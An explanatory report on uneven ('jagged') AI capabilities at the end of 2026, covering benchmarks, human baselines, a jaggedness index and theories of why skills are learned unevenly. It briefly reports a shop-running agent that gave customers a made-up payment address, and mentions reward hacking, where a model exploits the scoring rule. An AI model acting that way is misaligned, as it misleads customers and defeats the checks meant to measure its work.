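# Uneven AI capabilities and the expectation that they will broaden

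## What uneven capability means and why many expect it to broaden

In November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for 167 years, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). But two months earlier OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as people who have never seen the games. The score also depends on the harness, the software that passes the model the state of the game and keeps its notes between moves. With OpenAI's own harness the same model scored 99.9%, as Constantin reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*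 (2026).

Researchers call an AI model's capability uneven, or "jagged", when its strengths and weaknesses fall across tasks very differently from a human's. Nobody is equally good at everything, so Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the human ones, whatever its overall level. A model that trailed people by the same margin on every task would therefore count as smooth.

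The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment on management consultants. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner traces it to Ethan Mollick, one of the experiment's authors, and credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with spreading it. Karpathy's phrase was "jagged intelligence", as Gans notes in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026).

### How developers make and test a model

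Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, begin with pretraining. The model processes very large amounts of text as a sequence of tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and at each point predicts the next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve these predictions.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, showed uneven capability in a small language model trained only on solutions to the 15 puzzle, a game in which the player slides fifteen numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four grid. The model's vocabulary had 17 tokens, one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop for "solved". A conventional program solved a million random boards, and the model learned to predict which tile that program would move next. The model failed on only two of 3,000 new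 boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from finished, it made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that could not move, and lost. It also failed on a board that was already solved, and it had assigned its first wrong moves a probability above 97%. Although every training solution passed through a nearly finished board at the end, hardly any had started from one.

Pretraining on ordinary text teaches a model to continue text plausibly. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training shifts the model towards those that scored well. This works best on verifiable tasks, where results are easy to check reliably, such as code that must pass tests or a proof that a computer can check. Toner credits reinforcement learning with the fast progress in mathematics and programming. Her counterexample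 is arranging a child's summer across competing camps, which is intellectually much easier but has no obvious score. To give models more to practise on, developers build training environments, which are simulated tasks with a scoring rule.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Toner recounts a 2025 trial in which Anthropic set up its model Claude as an agent to run a small office shop. Claude chose stock, set prices and took requests from staff. It also passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, gave customers a made-up payment address, and sold metal objects at a loss because it had not checked their cost.

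Testers usually compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A raw score is little help in judging unevenness without a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The choice of group matters because the same model can look superhuman beside average adults and mediocre beside specialists. A capability profile is a set of scores across tasks or abilities, each compared with such a baseline.

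### Moravec's paradox

Machine abilities were uneven long before language models. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Erdil (2024) writes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

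In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled the surprise that came in the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs of the time could reason about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had desk-sized computers that were among the world's top hundred chess players, but somebody had to type in the moves. A machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

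Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have relied on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become efficient at both. People take these skills for granted because everyone has them. Rational thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people do it badly, though until recently nothing else did it better. Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perception and movement. He thought this deficit was temporary. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, and he expected hardware to match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years.

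The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a sample of all tasks, including the dull ones that are easy for both people and machines (tic-tac-toe) and the hopeless ones that are hard for both (predicting stock prices). Researchers ignore both groups, so the remaining tasks seem to show an inverse relation between human and machine difficulty. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until performance at recognising objects rose sharply around 2012. This is a strong objection to using the paradox as a forecasting rule, but a much weaker one to the plainer observation that human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty, which Narayanan's own examples support.

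### The consultants' experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), the study that gave jaggedness its name, measured how the mismatch affects people who rely on a model at work. The researchers recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at that level. After everyone had done a task without AI, the researchers randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4 (the most capable model available at the time), or with GPT-4 plus a short course in how to instruct it.

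About half the participants, 385 people, did 18 tasks to develop an idea for a new shoe, including brainstorming, market analysis and writing a press release. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 did this kind of work well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and human graders rated the quality of their answers about 32% higher.

The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the right answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the correct recommendation, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 plus the course. The AI users' recommendations still scored higher for coherence, so it was hard to tell from the writing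 which ones were wrong.

The consultants knew both kinds of work well, and the designers had aimed for comparable difficulty, but the consultants' familiarity with the work did not tell them which tasks GPT-4 could handle. The study cannot show how common such misleading tasks are, because the researchers built the brand problem to defeat GPT-4 and used only one problem of that kind. The figures also describe what GPT-4 could do in the spring of 2023, and the model is long obsolete.

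### The argument that competence will spread

Many people who know this history still expect AI to become competent across most fields, and quickly. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. The training methods are general. Nothing in pretraining or reinforcement learning is specific to mathematics or code, so the same recipe applies wherever developers have data or a scoring rule.
2. A machine that can do a task can do it faster than people, and in many copies at once.
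3. Weak areas attract effort. A visible gap is a research target and an unserved market, and developers have the money to pursue it.
4. Therefore competence spreads quickly from the fields where it first appears to most of the others.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, gives an early statement of the second premise. It argues that AI systems can act faster, absorb more knowledge and communicate at higher bandwidth than humans, and that developers can replicate them by the millions. The paper also supports the third premise, describing companies racing to build generalist systems that match or exceed people in most cognitive work. It reports that investment in training the best models was tripling every year and that companies had enough cash to scale up the largest training runs by a factor of 100 to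 1,000. It also acknowledges that AI systems at the time lacked important abilities and that nobody knew how long those would take to develop.

On the first premise, the sceptic Kruer (2026) grants in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* that the leading laboratories have a general recipe for teaching a model almost any specific task with clearly defined levels of performance. But he argues that the resulting ability does not extend far, because small changes to a familiar kind of task cause outright failure or reward hacking, in which the model exploits the scoring rule instead of doing the job. If he is right, the general method produces a long list of separately trained skills, which grows only as fast as experts can specify what good work looks like. Much of the disagreement about "quickly" is about this point.

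The second premise also gives a rough way to detect remaining gaps. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in August 2026, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He reasoned that models could not yet be better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, because at their speed they would then have produced far more results. He expected his assessment to become outdated quickly. By late November, VentureBeat was reporting that ten days had brought the Riemann proof and a steady stream of solved combinatorial conjectures, though human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

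Speed and copying multiply the abilities an AI already has. A million copies of the shop agent would also have sold metal objects at a loss. The second premise therefore helps competence spread only if the copies can close the gaps themselves, for instance by doing the necessary research. According to Toner, people who expect unevenness to disappear argue that AI will be bad at some things only until it can automate AI research, and will then fix the rest.

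### Three shapes for the future

Toner starts from a diagram by Mollick in which a dashed line joins tasks that people find about equally hard. The boundary of AI ability zigzags across this line, so AI can easily do some of these tasks but can't do others. As models improve, they could gain most where they are already strong, improve evenly across tasks, or catch up where they are weak. The numbered argument implies that they will catch up, at least eventually. Toner suspects that the unevenness may last, but stresses that this is compatible with AI overtaking people at nearly everything in the long run and with severe disruption before then.

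The three shapes would produce different patterns of test results, and Morris and colleagues propose a measure that can distinguish them. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. The result is how far above or below the human average the model scored, in units that can be compared across tasks. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across all the tasks. It is zero when the model is equally far ahead of people, or equally far behind them, on every task.

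With invented round numbers for two tasks, the shapes look like this:

| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | +2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Peaks rise further | +3 | −1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Boundary moves out evenly | +3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hollows fill in | +2 | +1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The index can distinguish the three cases, but the average can't, because it rises in all of them. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with two Google models, tested on a mathematics contest, the AIME, and a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 in the contest, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so it was 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On the puzzles it was 1.02 below. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 above the human average in the contest and 0.47 above on the puzzles, and the index fell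 from 1.50 to 0.91. On these two tasks, which the paper uses only to illustrate the method, the weaker ability was catching up with the stronger one. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have also risen. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score as 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. The September score was 62.7%.

Such figures can understate a model's strengths. The AIME has only fifteen questions, and a perfect score is just 2.5 standard deviations above that human average. A model with a perfect score can't score any higher, even if it goes on to prove famous theorems. Morris and colleagues also suggest capping every result, for example at three, so that extreme values do not dominate the index. Both limits hide further gains in a model's strongest areas, while gains in its weak areas still show. To detect gains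 in the strongest areas, testers need tasks hard enough that the best models still fail some of them.

The apparent change in unevenness also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Gans pictures a model's knowledge as a bridge on pylons, with safe spans of 2 metres alternating with dangerous ones of 8. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. This halves the difference between them, so the model's knowledge looks more even, but the dangerous spans are still four times as long as the safe ones and still make up 80% of the crossing.

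## Where AI systems are strong and weak at the end of 2026

Frontier models have advanced most in mathematics, and their scores on one benchmark show how quickly. FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, is a set of very hard problems kept off the public internet. Its top level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025 with 48 problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them. GPT-5 Pro later solved six, or 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that had been beyond every AI, according to the Chinese technology site 量子位 (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are now too high to tell strong models apart.

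OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20, which makes it possible to check whether that access inflates the scores of OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and leaked answers would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI could see.

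A saturated test can't show where a model's ability ends. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* used a harder one, made up of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. It gave five models $300 per problem to prove or disprove each conjecture without human guidance in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

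Adamczewski and Bloom wanted a fixed list because announcements of AI proofs leave out the failures, and often the cost and the amount of human help. The 3% also needs careful reading, because Bloom picked the 68 problems from 652 open ones partly for their difficulty, and he could not include any Erdős problem that an AI had already solved. No human had solved any of the 68 either, so the human baseline is zero.

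The leading models also have different strengths. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

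### Expert questions and specialist work

Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning across many disciplines, and is designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. The best AI score was 8% in early 2025. Frontier models still gained 30 percentage points in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools.

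Success at research mathematics does not guarantee a high rank on this exam. GPT-6 Astra came last on it in OpenAI's comparison tables, as the consultancy noze noted in *GPT-6 Astra*. Noze found a larger discrepancy in computer security. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, but 39% on a benchmark that its designers had rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Training data probably includes published accounts of old flaws, so some of the perfect score may reflect recall. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit. Either way, 39% is the better guide to how the model would do against software whose flaws nobody has written about.

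The level in a profession depends just as much on what the test requires. Stanford HAI found scores between 60% and 90% on benchmarks in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, with the top 15 models sometimes within three points of each other. On GDPx, a newer benchmark that also includes finance and law, the best model scored 12%. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes the benchmark as a test of general ability in agents. Its 206 tasks, which 14 specialist data companies helped write, cover eleven fields, including chip design, biology, quantitative trading and materials science.

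The 12% score shows that a model can answer most questions about a field correctly and still fail most of the demanding jobs in it. The score does not by itself put the model below human specialists, because most of them might fail tasks this hard too. The GDPx ranking also shows the split between mathematics and code. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, ranked first overall in late November, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) rated it bad at software engineering.

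Many of the highest scores come from the companies that sell the models. Stanford HAI notes that outside testers have in several cases measured lower scores than the developer reported, and that results are hard to compare because developers prompt their models in different ways.

### Driving and housework

Machines still trail people at most work that involves seeing and moving, and driving is the main exception. Waymo's driverless taxis made about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. In China, Apollo Go completed 11 million driverless rides that year, 175% more than the year before. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune reported that month that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

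The figure is Waymo's own, and it describes driving under favourable conditions. Driverless services have mostly operated where the weather is good, and people off site can take over when a car needs help. Although most people are more likely than a Waymo car to crash over a year of driving, the cars have failed in ways that an ordinary driver would not. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

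Household robots are much further behind. Stanford HAI's report puts their success rate on household tasks at 12%, compared with 89.4% on RLBench, where a robot handles objects in a software simulation. The report attributes the gap to homes being less predictable than laboratory settings. Its data end in March 2026, so the 12% may be out of date, but robots would have had to improve very quickly to close the gap by the end of the year.

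### Clocks and eye charts

Reading an analog clock became a standard example of an AI weakness in September 2025, when Alek Safar launched a benchmark called ClockBench. He showed 180 clock faces to eleven models and five people. The people read 89.1% correctly and the best model 13.3%. When they misread a clock, people were typically off by three minutes and the best model by an hour.

AI systems still read clock faces less accurately than people do, but the gap has been shrinking fast. Stanford HAI, with data to March 2026, puts the best model at 50.1% and people at 90.1%. Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* that by September 2026 the best of 36 models, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, read 66.7% of the faces correctly, compared with 90.7% for people. The gap fell from 76 percentage points to 24 in a year. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.6, so the gap may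 now be smaller.

Scores also depend heavily on the test images. In a Chinese study a year before ClockBench, GPT-4o read clocks and gauges with 54.8% accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. The lower ClockBench score of 13.3% reflected a harder test rather than worse models.

Models misread clocks partly for geometric reasons. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* describes models that read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the label, and much less accurately when the tip stops short. The hour hand ends well inside the ring of numerals, so the model has to extend the line internally to find the numeral it points at. A model that picks the neighbouring numeral will be an hour off, which may explain the size of the errors at ClockBench's launch. The same fault should affect readings of speedometers, compasses and pressure gauges.

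Drawing clocks is a separate problem that stems from the training data, because watch advertisements almost always show ten past ten. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 52 image generators on pictures of three identical clocks. When the request did not mention a time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. When the request was for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, the 20 current models got all three right in 34% of images. This scoring is strict, since if mistakes on the three clocks were independent, a 34% success rate would mean that about 70% of individual clocks were right.

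Describing the position of the hands in words did not help, as the rate was 30%, statistically no different from 34%. Adding a drawing of a dial showing the correct time raised it to 75%. Most of the failures therefore came from turning a stated time into a picture, and far fewer came from drawing a clock when the model had one to copy. Cazzaniga used two AI models to read the dials in the finished images, and they agreed on at least 96% of them. This suggests that plain, uniform dials are far easier to read than ClockBench's, although both models could have made the same mistakes.

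An eye chart is an even simpler picture. One kind repeats a single shape turned in different directions, and the patient says which way each one faces. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports a July 2026 test in which popular models read charts of 61 symbols, both in a fast mode and in a "thinking" mode, where the model reasons at length before answering.

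| Model family | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% |

AI systems' accuracy at reading an eye chart ranges from almost perfect to less than 50%, depending on the model, mode and instructions. The best and worst models in fast mode were 54 points apart on identical charts. Extra reasoning moved Grok from third place to first but made GPT slightly worse. The wording of the request mattered about as much as the choice of model. Claude, accessed through its API, read 98.6% of symbols correctly with the full instructions and 50.1% with a shortened version.

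### Putting a number on the spread

The jaggedness index condenses results like these into one figure. In the notation of Morris and colleagues, a model's distance from the human average on one task is

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the model's score, and μ and σ are the human average and standard deviation. They clip z at a limit C in both directions, for example at 3. For N tasks with an average of z̄, the index is then

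J = √( [(z₁ − z̄)² + (z₂ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²] / N )

Morris and colleagues compared two Gemini models on two tasks, the mathematics contest and the visual puzzles. With two tasks, J is always half the distance between the z values, so it adds no information beyond the two scores. The z values were 1.99 and −1.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gives a J of about 1.50, and 2.29 and 0.47 for Gemini 3 Pro, which gives 0.91.

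More tasks would make the index more informative, but the same model's index would then depend on which tasks the tester chose. If Gemini 3 Pro also took a test of household skills and scored 2 standard deviations below the human average, its index would rise from 0.91 to 1.76, and it would look more uneven than its predecessor did on two tasks. If the tester instead used nine mathematics contests, all with a z of 2.29, and one set of visual puzzles, the index would fall to 0.55.

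The second distortion can arise because researchers test some abilities far more than others. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) sorted 15,934 papers on language models from four major conferences by which of 14 broad abilities each one studied. Language meaning appeared in 22.3% of papers and reasoning in 21.3%, while six of the abilities appeared in fewer than 2% each. Within ten of the 14, at least 90% of the papers studied the same subskill. An index built from whatever benchmarks exist would count a few well-studied skills many times and could miss a serious weakness.

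Morris and colleagues discuss drawing up the list of tasks from the mental abilities that psychologists measure, from practical skills such as coding and writing, or from what customers use AI for. Practical skills mean the most to users, but a list of them has no natural end. One American list has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. Usage data change as prices and habits change, and they leave out work that nobody yet gives to AI, perhaps because AI is bad at it. For GDPx, Kan and colleagues used a commercial rule instead, leaving out government, real estate and insurance because they expect AI to earn its first trillion dollars elsewhere. That rule is sensible for tracking revenue but would give a poor picture of unevenness.

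The human baseline needs the same care. In the worked example, the contest average comes from experts, while the puzzle average is not limited to experts. Average adults would score far lower in the contest, so using them as the baseline for both would raise the mathematical peak and increase the index.

Clipping will hide more unevenness as models improve. If a model scores 3.5 standard deviations above people on one task and 40 above on another, a limit of 3 reduces both values to 3, and the index, J, is zero. A weaker model with values of 2.5 and 3 would have a J of 0.25 and would count as more uneven. J is zero for any model that exceeds the limit on every task, however much its abilities differ. Morris and colleagues call the limit "somewhat arbitrary" and propose tying it to a human percentile. The 99th percentile corresponds to a limit of 2.3, which Gemini 3 Pro had already almost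 reached in mathematics, with 2.29. They also mention replacing the standard deviation with a measure based on medians, which extreme values affect less.

For now the index is most useful for comparing two models on the same long list of tasks, with the individual z values printed next to it. Two models can have the same J but be weak at completely different tasks, and a buyer needs to know which ones.

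### A profile of eight abilities

Psychologists have spent decades sorting human abilities into categories, and these categories are a more principled list than a collection of popular benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues used this kind of list in 2025 to define artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. The leading frameworks have ten to twenty top-level categories, which Morris and colleagues consider about the right number to make gaps visible.

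Testing one ability at a time is difficult because nearly every task needs several. A question about where a character in a story left some keys requires language, memory, and some understanding of people and objects. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the abilities statistically. They listed 18 and wrote a scale for each, from 0 (the task does not need this ability) to 5 (it needs a very high level). Two AI models then rated almost 20,000 questions from 22 existing benchmarks on those scales. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed too much and merged the rest into eight groups that tended to occur together. They then gave the questions to six AI systems and estimated each system's level of each ability from its pattern of right and wrong answers.

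The averages across the six systems were as follows.

| Ability | Accuracy on questions that need it | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Integrating and controlling information | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory (particular events) | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 57.3% | 1.99 |
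| Instrumental reasoning (means and ends) | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence (objects persist when out of sight) | 45.8% | 0.29 |

Accuracy is nearly the same across abilities, while the estimated levels range from 0.29 to 5.59. This is because Prunty and colleagues use a statistical model in which the weakest ability counts most. For example, a question might need level 2 in both general knowledge and object permanence. The average system exceeds the first requirement by 3.59 and falls short of the second by 1.71. If strengths could make up for weaknesses, the average margin would be +0.94 and the chance of a right answer about 72%. The model's formula instead gives a combined margin of −1.02 and a chance of about 26%. (Both percentages leave out a constant that the model adds to every question.) Almost every question needs knowledge and language, so failures on questions about objects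 also lower the accuracy for knowledge and language, and the raw percentages don't show how much the abilities differ.

The formula is an assumption. Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated systems with known abilities, and it recovered their profiles well, but the simulation used the same formula as the analysis. They leave open whether real tasks follow that formula. The estimates at the two ends of the table are the least certain. No question in the set required more than level 4 of any ability, so the 5.59 for general knowledge means little more than "above everything tested." The method was also worst at separating the three weakest abilities from the others.

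The profile also has no human baseline. The researchers expected most adults to manage level 1 and only a small minority to manage level 5, but they did not test people, and a 4 in one ability may not be as hard to reach as a 4 in another. The table therefore can't show that AI is worse than people at tracking objects, and its figures can't be used in the jaggedness index. It is better evidence of which systems differ from each other, and in which abilities.

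All six systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI, had similar profiles, and the differences between abilities were much larger than those between systems. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was ahead mainly in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next best system scored 2.37. Its knowledge and language were only a little better than the other systems'. So one of the three weak areas had partly improved, as people who expect AI to broaden would predict. Object permanence and instrumental reasoning remained among Gemini's weakest abilities.

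The planning result matters for employers because when Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which abilities their work required, planning was among the most heavily weighted for nearly every activity, from checking to managing people. But none of the six systems is a frontier model at the end of 2026, and three were small, cheap versions even when new. The study describes well what older chatbots had in common, but the eye charts are a reason not to assume that the newest models have equally similar profiles.

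### Why users find it hard to see the weak spots

A user who knew exactly where a model was unreliable could simply do those tasks another way. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, offers a mathematical account of why this knowledge is hard to get. Picture all possible tasks along a line. The model knows the right answer at scattered points, the pylons of Gans's bridge, and has to guess in between from the nearest points on either side. The correct answer varies irregularly along the line, so guesses get worse with distance from a known point. For a task at distance a from the known point on its left and b from the one on its right, the expected squared error is

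ab / (a + b)

The product of a point's distances to the pylons on either side, divided by the length of the span, is (1 × 1) / 2 = 0.5 in the middle of a 2-metre span and (4 × 4) / 8 = 2 in the middle of an 8-metre span, four times as much. Right next to a pylon it is almost zero, whatever the length of the span. Two tasks that look alike to a user can therefore have very different chances of going wrong, and the model's answers look equally finished.

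Users also run into an AI system's weak areas more often than a simple average suggests, because the wide gaps between known points contain more tasks. Suppose one gap is 2 units long and another is 8. The average gap is 5 units, but if tasks are spread evenly, 80% of them fall in the longer gap, so the average gap around a task is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 units. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why passengers find buses more crowded than the bus company's average implies, because more passengers are on the full ones. When the known points fall at random, which is Gans's main case, the gap around a randomly chosen task is on average twice as long as the average gap.

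A user who can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres is right to stay off a bridge with a published average span of 5 metres, because some spans are longer than 6 and the user can't see which. If the pylons were visible, the same user could cross the short spans and avoid the long ones, so the bridge would be useful even with no new pylons. Gans concludes that information about where a model is reliable can be as valuable as a better model, especially when the model is not yet good enough to trust blindly.

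The argument depends on how the tester calculates the average. If a benchmark sampled tasks in the proportions in which users bring them, it would give the equivalent of the 6.8-metre figure, and there would be no paradox. But few benchmarks sample tasks this way. Fang and colleagues found in their survey that research was concentrated on a few abilities. If models perform best on the abilities researchers test most, published scores will be too favourable, for much the same reason as the engineer's average.

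The single line is the more serious simplification, because real tasks differ in many ways, such as subject, length, format and wording. A small change in any of these can take a user from a task the system does reliably to one where it may fail, even if the change wouldn't seem to a person to make the task harder. Claude's accuracy on eye charts halved when the instructions were shortened. Bhatia's puzzle model solved scrambled boards but failed on a board that was one move from finished.

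Users can learn from experience where a model works, but Gans shows that there is a limit to how quickly they can do so. Even an ideal learner needs more trials when tasks differ in more ways and when reliability changes more abruptly between them. A user who avoids a kind of task after one bad result gets no further evidence about it, and will not notice if the result was a fluke or the model has since improved. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three months, so users who had worked out where the first model could be trusted soon had to do the same for the second.

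## Why AI learns some tasks long before others

Users would find a model's weak spots more easily if they knew what causes them. Researchers have proposed that a model may be weak at a skill because the skill is rarely useful in the training data, because its results are hard to check, or because the model never receives part of the task. Moravec's older explanation is that evolution gave people a long head start at some skills. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about which weaknesses more training will remove.

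### Skills that come up often

During pretraining a model improves at predicting the next token, and some skills, such as grammar, help with that far more often than others, such as knowing the rules of croquet. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this observation into a mathematical model in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, or quanta, each a fact, a procedure or some other basic skill. In their model, a network either has a piece or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful pieces first.

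They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law. If k is a skill's rank, from the most used to the least used, the share of predictions that skill k helps with is proportional to

1 / k^(α+1)

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly use falls off. Once a network has learned the first n skills, the avoidable part of its error is roughly proportional to 1 / n^α.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simpler version, in which the average error is about equal to the combined frequency of all the skills a model has not yet learned. Take an invented language with 1,000 skills, where skill k comes up in proportion to 1/k. Skill 1 is then useful in about one training example in 7.5, skill 100 in one in 750, and skill 1,000 in one in 7,500. If the model needs 1,000 relevant examples to learn any skill, training goes like this:

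| Training examples | Skills learned | Average error | Error on skill 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 1 | 87% | 100% |
| 75,000 | 10 | 61% | 100% |
| 750,000 | 100 | 31% | 0% |
| 7,500,000 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

The average error falls steadily, by 26 to 31 points with each tenfold increase in data. But a user who needs only skill 100 sees no progress for almost 749,000 examples, and then the model can suddenly do the task. When that happens, the average error drops by just 0.13 points.

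Learning rare skills this way takes a much larger network. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at about 0.083 from the error of real language models of different sizes. At that value, a network has to learn about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its avoidable error and, in their model, has to be about 4,200 times as large.

They first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input was a row of 100 zeros and ones, and the network had to work out whether three particular digits added up to an odd or an even number. The subtask determined which three. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order from most to least frequent, while the average error fell smoothly.

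The evidence from real language models was weaker. Predictions for most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than at one, so either each prediction depends on many skills or the skills aren't really separate. The researchers also grouped 10,000 of a small model's correct predictions by which parts of the network they relied on. They expected the group sizes to fall off with an exponent of 1.08, but measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. They say the assumption that skills are separate is probably their riskiest.

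In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test. They invented two small tasks that ordinary text would not contain; one was comparing two tokens by a hidden ranking. They then mixed examples into the pretraining data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A model processes its training text in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one. The examples appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. The models learned the more frequent tasks first, and only the larger models learned the rare ones.

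The small models failed partly because they forgot. A rare example moved a small model slightly towards the right solution, but adjustments for common tasks undid the change before the next rare example arrived. Larger models kept more of the change. When the researchers supplied the same number of examples in clumps, with long gaps between the clumps, the models learned less.

A task's complexity affects how early a model learns it too. In the simplified mathematical version of their experiment, Huang and colleagues show that each feature's priority equals the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's contribution to solving it. Suppose one task makes up 10% of the data and depends on a single feature, while another makes up 30% and depends equally on ten. The first task's feature has a priority of 0.1 and each of the second task's features has 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the model learns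 the less common task first.

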